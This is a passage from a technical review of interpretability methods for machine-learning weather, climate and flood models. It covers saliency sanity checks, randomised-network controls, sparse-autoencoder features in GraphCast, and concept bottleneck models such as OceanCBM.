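The randomisation score comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys everything the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be showing what it learned.

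Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the first test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorize them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognize digits.

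Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network. A method fails their tests if its maps barely change when the network's weights or the training labels are randomized. Such a method may still reveal something about the network's architecture, but a researcher cannot use it to find errors in the network or to learn which relationships the network picked up from the data.

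For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the correlation between the original and scrambled maps fell to zero almost at once when the signs were included. With absolute values it stayed higher, and the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose the sea off Peru is 3°C warmer than normal, the rest of the ocean differs from normal by 0.3°C, and a scrambled network has random gradients of about 0.1 everywhere. The attributions are then about 0.3 off Peru and 0.03 elsewhere, with random signs. A map of absolute values would clearly highlight the El Niño region even though the scrambled network contains no information about El Niño.

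Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. If a method reversed the sign of every value on a correct gradient map, its score would not change, since the maps for the trained and scrambled networks would both be reversed. The outcome also depends on the set-up:

- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that it varies with how researchers draw the random weights. Scrambling may also make the network less smooth, so a map could change simply because its gradients are noisier.
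- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On this task guided backpropagation passed, and its maps highlighted the right object.

A good control makes the result easier to interpret. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on a weather network similar to GraphCast. They made five scrambled copies of the network and compared the copies' maps with each other and with the trained network's map. The copies' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's map. Because the copies share a design and an input, the similarity among their maps shows how much of a map the design and input can produce without any learning.

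Lucatelli and colleagues also set each of the network's 166 input fields to its average and measured how much the forecast changed. The changes followed the attributions more closely than the size of the input values. In a related test on single values, they never removed the latest value of the target variable at the target point. The network copies that value directly to its output, so removing it would have made any explanation that ranked it first look faithful.

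One of their cases was a poor six-hour rainfall forecast for Hurricane Laura in August 2020. The attributions gave most weight to temperature and pressure patterns high in the atmosphere and very little to moisture and wind, which drive rain. The tests support the conclusion that the network actually relied on the wrong variables. Like the checks that Koprolin and colleagues ran on Aurora, they compare the explanation with the network, not with the atmosphere.

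### Stable explanations near a tipping point

Higgs and colleagues object that robustness may be the wrong goal for a system in which small changes can have large effects. Suppose a forecast is tanh(5x), where x is the ocean's heat content relative to a threshold. The forecast's sensitivity to x is 5 at the threshold and about 0.13 half a unit away, so a correct sensitivity map has to change almost fortyfold between these two states. A method that reported the average of the two values in both states would be perfectly robust, but it would be wrong in both.

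An explanation can also be unstable because the network itself is unstable. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the usual scores mix the network's instability with the explanation method's. The tests on artificial data, with handmade and trained networks, showed how much of the instability can come from the network.

Rerunning the network helps separate these cases. In the example, raising x by 0.01 raises the forecast by 0.05 at the threshold and by about 0.001 half a unit away. This confirms that the change in the explanation reflects a real change in the network's sensitivity to x, but it does not show whether the ocean has the same threshold.

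Hui and colleagues object to adding independent random numbers to every grid point because this produces a speckled ocean that could not exist. Their robustness score uses real neighbouring states instead. In their simulation, the closest 1% of states gave 3,600 neighbours. Observations provide fewer than 150 examples for each calendar month, so the closest 1% would be only one or two, and those might not look much like the present ocean. Real neighbours can also lie on opposite sides of a threshold, so using them does not answer the objection about tipping points.

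### Masks and impossible oceans

Faithfulness scores have a similar problem to Shapley values and occlusion, because masking creates off-manifold inputs, which don't resemble real data. For example, resetting one grid point to its normal temperature during an El Niño leaves a cold spot surrounded by warm water. Physical balances also link different variables, so changing temperature without a matching change in pressure may be just as unrealistic.

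Higgs and colleagues suggest changing "super-features" instead, which are groups of physically related values, such as a connected body of warm water or a set of coupled fields. Hui and colleagues move the whole input along a broad pattern. Both proposals make the altered states more plausible, but if two neighbouring points always move together, the test cannot show which of them the network uses. The choice of groups also affects the answer, as it did for the fog network FogNet.

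Testing single points is therefore better for finding out what the function does, while testing groups is better for finding out how the forecast responds to changes that could happen. Group tests are usually more relevant to a claim about a physical precursor. Retraining a network on the regions that a map highlights avoids masks, but it shows only that those regions hold enough information for a good forecast.

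Hui and colleagues also reject the idea that a good explanation is concentrated in a few points. They score smoothness instead, because the equations of physics usually produce smooth patterns. The two criteria can rank maps in opposite orders. A map with a single bright grid point is almost perfectly concise but scores 0 for smoothness, while a uniform map scores 1 for smoothness and is the least concise map possible. Smoothness is the more reasonable expectation for El Niño precursors, which are broad, but it would not be for a narrow current or front.

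A randomisation test would be a useful addition to their scheme. It would detect a map that merely copied the input anomaly, because randomising the network's weights would not change such a map.

### When methods agree

In 2023, Ham and colleagues trained a convolutional network to estimate annual global mean air temperature from precipitation maps. Higgs and colleagues, who review the study, report that occlusion identified "hotspot" regions that influenced the estimate, and that SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave consistent results. This agreement suggests that the hotspots are not an artifact of a single attribution method.

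Agreement with occlusion is more informative than agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because occlusion uses no gradients. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often give nearly the same result when they share a baseline, so using both may add almost nothing. But all three methods replace real values with reference values, so a poor reference or a strange model response to unrealistic inputs could distort all three results in the same way.

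More importantly, all the methods explain the same network. In the earlier wind-burst example, they would all correctly show that the network relies on the cool patch, even though the patch does not affect the real index.

Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. Deep SHAP and LRP may have differed over the North Atlantic because one was wrong, or because they measure different things. For a researcher with limited time, explaining several retrained networks with one suitable method is often more useful than explaining one network with several methods, because only the first approach tests whether the data determine the explanation.

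### Expert judgement

Most attribution studies rely on an expert to separate physical signals from artefacts. An expert can notice problems that no score measures, such as an apparent ocean front that follows the edge of a network's patches. But experts can disagree, as Higgs and colleagues note, and they may accept a map because it matches what they already believe.

Adebayo and colleagues raise the same concern about edge detectors. The edges of a bird look like a reasonable explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will accept them. A climate scientist who expects to see the equatorial Pacific could make the same mistake with any method that multiplies by the input.

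The localisation score expresses an expert's expectation as a number, but this problem remains. When every method scored low for the North Atlantic, Bommer and colleagues suggested that they might have chosen the wrong region or the wrong size. The network may instead have ignored the region, or the methods may have missed the network's use of it. Researchers cannot tell from the score which of these happened, and if they change the region until the score improves, it no longer tests the explanations.

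A blind comparison would make expert judgement more informative. Researchers could show an oceanographer pairs of unlabelled maps, one from the trained network and one from a scrambled copy of that network, and ask which is which. Someone guessing would get five out of five pairs right only about 3% of the time. If the expert could not tell the maps apart, the fact that the trained network's map looks plausible would be no evidence that the network had learned any physics.

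### Flood forecasts and three kinds of evidence

*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is about floods that occur when heavy rain coincides with a high sea level, which stops drains from emptying. It separates three kinds of evidence about an explanation: whether the explanation fits the network, whether it fits a physical simulator, and how much of it an untrained network already produces.

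The researchers' four networks forecast water levels from past levels and assumed future rain, tide, storm surge and gate settings. One was a graph neural network, one combined a neural network with a physics component, and two calculated a water balance step by step. They used exact Shapley values to divide each forecast peak among rain, surge and tide, which requires only eight combinations of the three inputs.

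For the physical comparison they used SWMM, a simulator of drainage systems, on an artificial coastal network. They ran each of 150 test storms many times with the same history and different future conditions, for example with 25 mm more rain or with the sea 30 cm higher at the outlet. They then calculated

k = median of (change in the network's peak / change in the simulated peak)

A k of 1 means the typical response has the right size, and 0 means there is typically no response.

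| Network | k for added rain | k for a higher sea | Rank correlation of rain attributions with the simulator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Water balance with neural correction | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Water balance only | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Exact Shapley values always add up to the difference from the reference forecast, so the attributions fit the networks by construction, for surge as well as rain. A surge attribution near zero accurately reflected how little the network responded to the sea, but in the simulator a higher sea raised water levels far inland.

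The rain attributions were better. All four networks ranked locations by the effect of rain much as the simulator did, with correlations at least twice those of untrained copies, so the networks had learned the ranking from data. But a network that ranked locations well could still get the direction of the response wrong. When the researchers added rain, the graph network predicted a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where the simulated peak rose. The hybrid made this mistake a tenth as often, although the two had the same rank correlation and were almost equally accurate in ordinary forecasts.

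Comparing trained networks with untrained copies mattered most for real data from the Miami-Dade canals in Florida. At the tidal stations, untrained networks with a physics component gave surge attributions comparable to the trained networks'. An engineer who saw only the trained network's attributions might have concluded that it had learned how surge affects the canals, but they could have come from the network's design.

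Zheng and colleagues also tried to check the explanations against observations alone. They replaced the predicted rain with the rain that fell, measured how the forecast changed, and tested whether it moved closer to the observed peak in the expected way. To test this check, they ran it on the simulated network with deliberately wrong responses. The looser version accepted every network that received only half the change in its inputs, and even accepted the hybrid when the change was reversed. The stricter version accepted the graph network's response to rain but rejected both water-balance networks, whose responses were closer to the simulator's.

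They therefore class the explanations for all six real regions as "not checkable" locally, and report them with the grade that each type of neural network received in simulation. That grade is only a rough guide to a real region. On the simulated coastal network, none of the four designs learned the effect of gates, weirs or pumps, but on a second simulated network, with no sea, all four recovered more than half of the response to its valves.

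## Reading a network's internals and building interpretable models

Input attribution treats a network as a single function from inputs to forecast. Two other approaches examine the steps in between. One breaks down the intermediate values that a trained network computes, and the other builds a new network whose intermediate steps have physical meanings. Both still need evidence that the explanation reflects what the network uses and that the network's behaviour matches the physics.

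### Splitting activations into features

GraphCast's mesh has 40,962 points, and the network processes them in 16 layers. In each layer, every point holds 512 numbers, called activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated conditions, which makes it hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the 512 activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

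activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Each pattern d, called a feature, is a fixed list of 512 numbers. The feature's strength at that point and time is z, and b is a constant. The SAE keeps only the 32 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary of features until the sums reproduce the activations as closely as possible.

Suppose there were only two activations, and the SAE's dictionary held the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could represent the activations (3, 4) with the first two features, at strengths of 3 and 4, or with the third alone, at a strength of 5. Someone who saw only the first activation, 3, could not tell whether it came from the first feature or the third.

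The training data contain no weather labels, so researchers have to work out afterward what each feature responds to.

### Physical features in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's eighth layer, using weather from 1979 to 2019. Some features followed the daily or seasonal cycle, and others resembled the tropical rain belt or the morning heating of deserts. Two rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data. The network may infer the ice from other variables, or the features may track something else near the poles that changes with the seasons. The researchers stress that they found only a correlation.

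For storms, they used maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking (high-pressure systems that stay in place for days). They tested how well each feature's strength at a mesh point predicted whether the point lay inside a marked event. They measured this with an F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match. The best cyclone feature scored 0.48, while the best single activation scored 0.01. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so 0.48 is far better than chance. For atmospheric rivers, a single activation scored 0.30, nearly as well as the features did. No feature matched blocking, and the best score there was 0.1.

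MacMillan and Ouellette then multiplied the cyclone feature's strength by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021. Larger factors produced stronger storms. At 1.5 the storm intensified unrealistically, but with the other factors it kept roughly the same track and died out over land. With moderate factors, the winds around the eye also matched the speeds calculated from the pressure field.

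This is good evidence that the feature affects GraphCast's storms. The physical balance is weaker evidence that the feature represents a cyclone as meteorologists define it, because GraphCast's later layers may turn many kinds of disturbance into plausible weather. The researchers do not rule this out.

### KAN-SAE and nonlinear features

In a common type of SAE, a feature's strength is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, argues that this is too rigid for weather, where a pattern may appear suddenly or level off once fully developed. Cheon's KAN-SAE gives each feature its own flexible curve but still combines the features linearly.

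Cheon tested KAN-SAE on SONNY, a small weather transformer, against an otherwise identical SAE with the standard threshold. Of 1,024 available features, KAN-SAE used 975 and the standard SAE used 566. KAN-SAE's features also overlapped less, with a median correlation of 0.076 compared with 0.092. KAN-SAE reproduced slightly less of the variance in the activations, 84.2% compared with 86.6%.

The KAN-SAE improved most clearly on the standard SAE for the European heatwave of June 2019. One KAN-SAE feature peaked within 2 degrees of the heatwave's centre, while the closest feature from the standard SAE was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. A blocking high caused the heatwave, so this result fits the failure to find a blocking feature in GraphCast with a standard SAE. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both SAEs had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm.

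However, this evidence comes from one heatwave, and the standard SAE was a weak baseline because nearly half its features were unused. The GraphCast SAEs had an extra training term that revives unused features, and a standard SAE with that term would be a fairer comparison. The two counts also define a used feature differently. Cheon counted a KAN-SAE feature as used if its curve had large enough coefficients, and chose the cut-off after looking at their distribution.

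Cheon also added the heatwave feature's pattern to SONNY's activations. The forecast warmed by up to 1.4°C on average over Europe and by more than 3°C in places, with little change elsewhere. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. Cheon takes this as a sign that the feature measures heatwave intensity, but any small enough change to a smooth network's activations produces a proportional response. It is more informative that the warming was concentrated over western Europe. Cheon shows these results only for this feature and does not compare them with the effect of adding a random pattern.

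### Random and untrained controls

As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, because these are present in the input data, so the cycles are not evidence of learning. In a comparison by eye of 20 features from each network, the strongest features of the trained network looked more like weather, while those of the untrained one mostly marked fixed regions. Without a cyclone score for the untrained network, we can't tell how much of the 0.48 comes from what GraphCast learned.

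Another control randomizes part of the SAE itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set either the features or their activation patterns to fixed random values. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) used a fixed random dictionary in SAEs that analyze numerical summaries of satellite images.

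| Test | Trained SAE | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues: interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Korznikov and colleagues: finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Korznikov and colleagues: editing the network's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Benson and colleagues: features matching at most one type of land cover or terrain | 88% | 89% |
| Benson and colleagues: variance left unexplained | 2.7% | 22% |

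Only the last row shows a large benefit from learning the dictionary. Benson and colleagues explain that sparsity alone makes features look specific. Their features are active on an average of 1.6% of pixels, too few to match a broad category such as forest, so most features match nothing.

Neither study involved forecasts, but the same concern applies to GraphCast's cyclone feature. Single activations are rarely zero anywhere, so they are poorly suited to marking something as small as a cyclone, and almost any sparse feature has an advantage over them. A random dictionary would be a stronger baseline than the single activation that scored 0.01, but neither the 2025 GraphCast study nor the KAN-SAE study reports this comparison.

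Features also change when researchers retrain the SAE. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* compares five SAEs trained separately on the same GraphCast layer. All five had features that followed cyclones, but the best feature's typical overlap with the storms ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Its lead over the second-best feature also varied, from a wide margin in one SAE to a near tie in another. Any single "cyclone feature" is therefore partly a product of its training run. Repeating the analysis in all 16 layers gave a more stable result. From the eighth layer on, the best features matched a cyclone's position six hours ahead more closely than its current position, as one would expect if GraphCast builds up its forecast gradually.

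### What happens when features are removed

A feature can match a storm without contributing to the forecast. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) tested whether two GraphCast features, one associated with rising air and one with low-level rotation, contributed to forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones. Reducing each feature to its normal level for the place and season made the forecast storms deepen less, by a median of 2.5 hPa for the first feature and 3.0 hPa for the second. Doing the same to control features that are active equally often around the world changed the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa.

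The gap is less impressive than it looks because the control features were only about 2% as active inside the storms as the rising-air features, so there was almost nothing to remove. Random changes of the same size as the real ones are a stricter control, but Gu and Last ran these only for a group of three rising-air features.

GraphCast tends to underestimate the strength of such storms, so they also tried amplifying the features. Amplifying the rising-air feature by the best factor for each storm reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but finding that factor requires knowing the outcome. When they chose each storm's factor using only the other six storms, the median error rose from 6.4 to 7.4 hPa. The rotation feature did much better in the same test, with an error of 2.5 hPa. Simply adding the average error of the other six storms to each forecast gave an error of 2.3 hPa. All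 these errors are relative to a reanalysis whose lowest pressures are more than 40 hPa too high for these storms.

Their most surprising result concerns a feature with no evident physical meaning, which is active at the same mesh points whatever the weather, even when the researchers rotate the whole atmosphere around the globe. Removing it increased the two-day forecast error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19%, while removing a feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. A researcher who studied only the features that resemble weather would miss this one, even though GraphCast's forecasts depend on it.

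### OceanCBM

A concept bottleneck model first predicts quantities that a scientist has named, then calculates its forecast from them. Suri, Ringel and Sonnewald (2026), in *OceanCBM*, applied this design to the mixed layer, the well-stirred water at the top of the ocean, whose heat content affects marine heatwaves. The network receives six months of maps of 12 variables for the North Atlantic and forecasts the layer's heat content one month ahead. It has four prescribed concepts:

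- the heat exchanged when the layer deepens into the water below
- vertical shear, the change of the current with depth, which promotes mixing
- buoyancy frequency, which measures how strongly differences in density resist mixing
- the rate at which the layer deepens or thins.

A fifth map, the "free concept", has no prescribed meaning. It is there because the four named processes do not cover everything that affects heat content. The final step is a weighted sum at each grid point:

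forecast = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅u + constant

Here c₁ to c₄ are the prescribed concepts and u is the free one. Training penalizes errors in the four prescribed concepts as well as in the forecast. The concepts' share of the penalty falls from 80% to 20%.

The bottleneck barely reduced forecast skill. Seasonal average correlations between forecast and actual anomalies were 0.912 to 0.921, compared with 0.913 to 0.922 for a similar network without concepts. The network predicted the concepts less well, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.67 for vertical shear.

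### Can information bypass the concepts?

The network could bypass the named concepts by putting the whole forecast into the free concept u, setting w₅ to 1 and giving the other concepts no weight. Suri and colleagues argue that this did not happen, because the free concept differs from the forecast along the main ocean currents and the differences change sign between winter and summer. These differences rule out an exact copy, but a forecast that was 95% free concept would also differ from it somewhere. Replacing the free concept with its average and measuring the loss of skill would show how much of the forecast's skill depends on it.

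We cannot settle this from the weights either, because the free concept has no fixed scale. Suri and colleagues measure each concept's contribution by the absolute size of its weight, but doubling u and halving w₅ would make the free concept's contribution look smaller without changing any forecast.

Information can also leak through the named concepts. Suri and colleagues trained a version without the free concept, and it forecast heat content just as well. In that version the correlation for vertical shear fell to between 0.53 and 0.57, yet some of its five training runs gave shear most of the weight. A shear map that matches real shear so loosely but supports such a good forecast probably contains other information about heat. They suggest that the free concept absorbs variation that would otherwise end up in shear. Feeding the true concept values into the final sum would test for leakage,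 because the forecast would get much worse if it depended on that extra information.

The free concept did make the weights more consistent between training runs, though they still varied, as they do in ordinary networks.

Suri and colleagues also examined the 2012 heatwave in the Gulf of Maine. In the months before it, the predicted concepts showed stronger layering than usual, which could have trapped heat near the surface. They conclude that heat from the atmosphere was a main driver, as earlier studies had found. But heat flow through the surface is an input to OceanCBM, not a concept, so the concept maps cannot measure its contribution. The choice of concepts limits the possible explanations, much as the heat-flow design did in the heatwave system that pointed to wind.

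### The argument for understanding components

O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing that a model passes a test. Statistical understanding means knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, which is what attribution provides. Component-level understanding means being able to identify the part of a model that makes it succeed or fail. They argue that climate scientists should aim for component-level understanding of neural networks, as they already do with physics-based models.

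In one of their examples, from 1995, several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat northward in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the models' clouds were the cause. When they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones, the implied heat flow turned toward the pole. This identified the component that needed work, which a map of influential inputs would not have done.

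In a similar case, an early neural weather network based on Fourier transforms became unstable in forecasts of around ten days. Its developers traced the problem to the transform, which treats the globe as a flat, repeating map and handles the poles badly. They replaced it with functions designed for a sphere, and the new network, SFNO, stayed stable in forecasts of up to a year.

A network with built-in conservation laws did better than one without them when the simulated climate was 4°C warmer, even though the unconstrained network was more accurate in the original climate. But a network that was only penalized during training for breaking the laws also did well in the warmer climate. The result is therefore stronger evidence for adding physics than for putting it in an identifiable component.

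O'Loughlin and colleagues consider it insufficient to score attribution methods on properties such as robustness, because the scores are themselves only statistics about inputs and outputs. They accept, however, that components interact, so knowing each part may not explain the whole, and that a reliable statistical relationship can be worth more than knowledge of one component.

SAE features meet part of the modellers' standard, since researchers can turn a feature up or down and watch the forecast change. But modellers write a cloud scheme to represent clouds, whereas researchers name an SAE feature afterward, based on what it correlates with. OceanCBM's concepts are named from the start, but leakage can make the names misleading. The entropic-learning El Niño model avoids both problems because it is simple enough to inspect directly, but it was not built for global weather forecasts.

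### The reply in favour of post-hoc methods

Post-hoc attribution takes little compute and works on existing networks. The gradients for cyclone Xynthia took minutes to compute on one processor. The GraphCast SAEs needed activations from at least 20 years of weather before their error levelled off, and a new version of GraphCast would need new SAEs. A concept bottleneck requires researchers to train a new forecasting model and decide in advance which processes matter. O'Loughlin and colleagues expect attribution to remain widespread because it is easy to use.

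Researchers can also check a network's sensitivities against an adjoint. The adjoint is independent of the network, so the objection to scores does not apply. This check can find faults that remain after researchers fix a component. SFNO's spherical functions fixed its instability, but its gradients later showed the unexplained dependence on humidity high in the atmosphere.

The adjoint comparison did not show which part of SFNO was responsible, just as the GraphCast comparison did not explain that network's false spike. To find the cause, researchers would need to change one component, retrain the network and compute the sensitivities again, which is the kind of experiment O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend.

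Interpretable models also need to be checked against physics. OceanCBM's named concepts do not guarantee that its heat forecast responds correctly to a change in the ocean. Its gradients are as easy to compute as any other network's, so researchers could compare them with gradients from the adjoint of an ocean model. To test the GraphCast features, researchers could strengthen a storm's low-level rotation in a physics-based hurricane model and compare the storm's deepening with GraphCast's response to amplifying the rotation feature.
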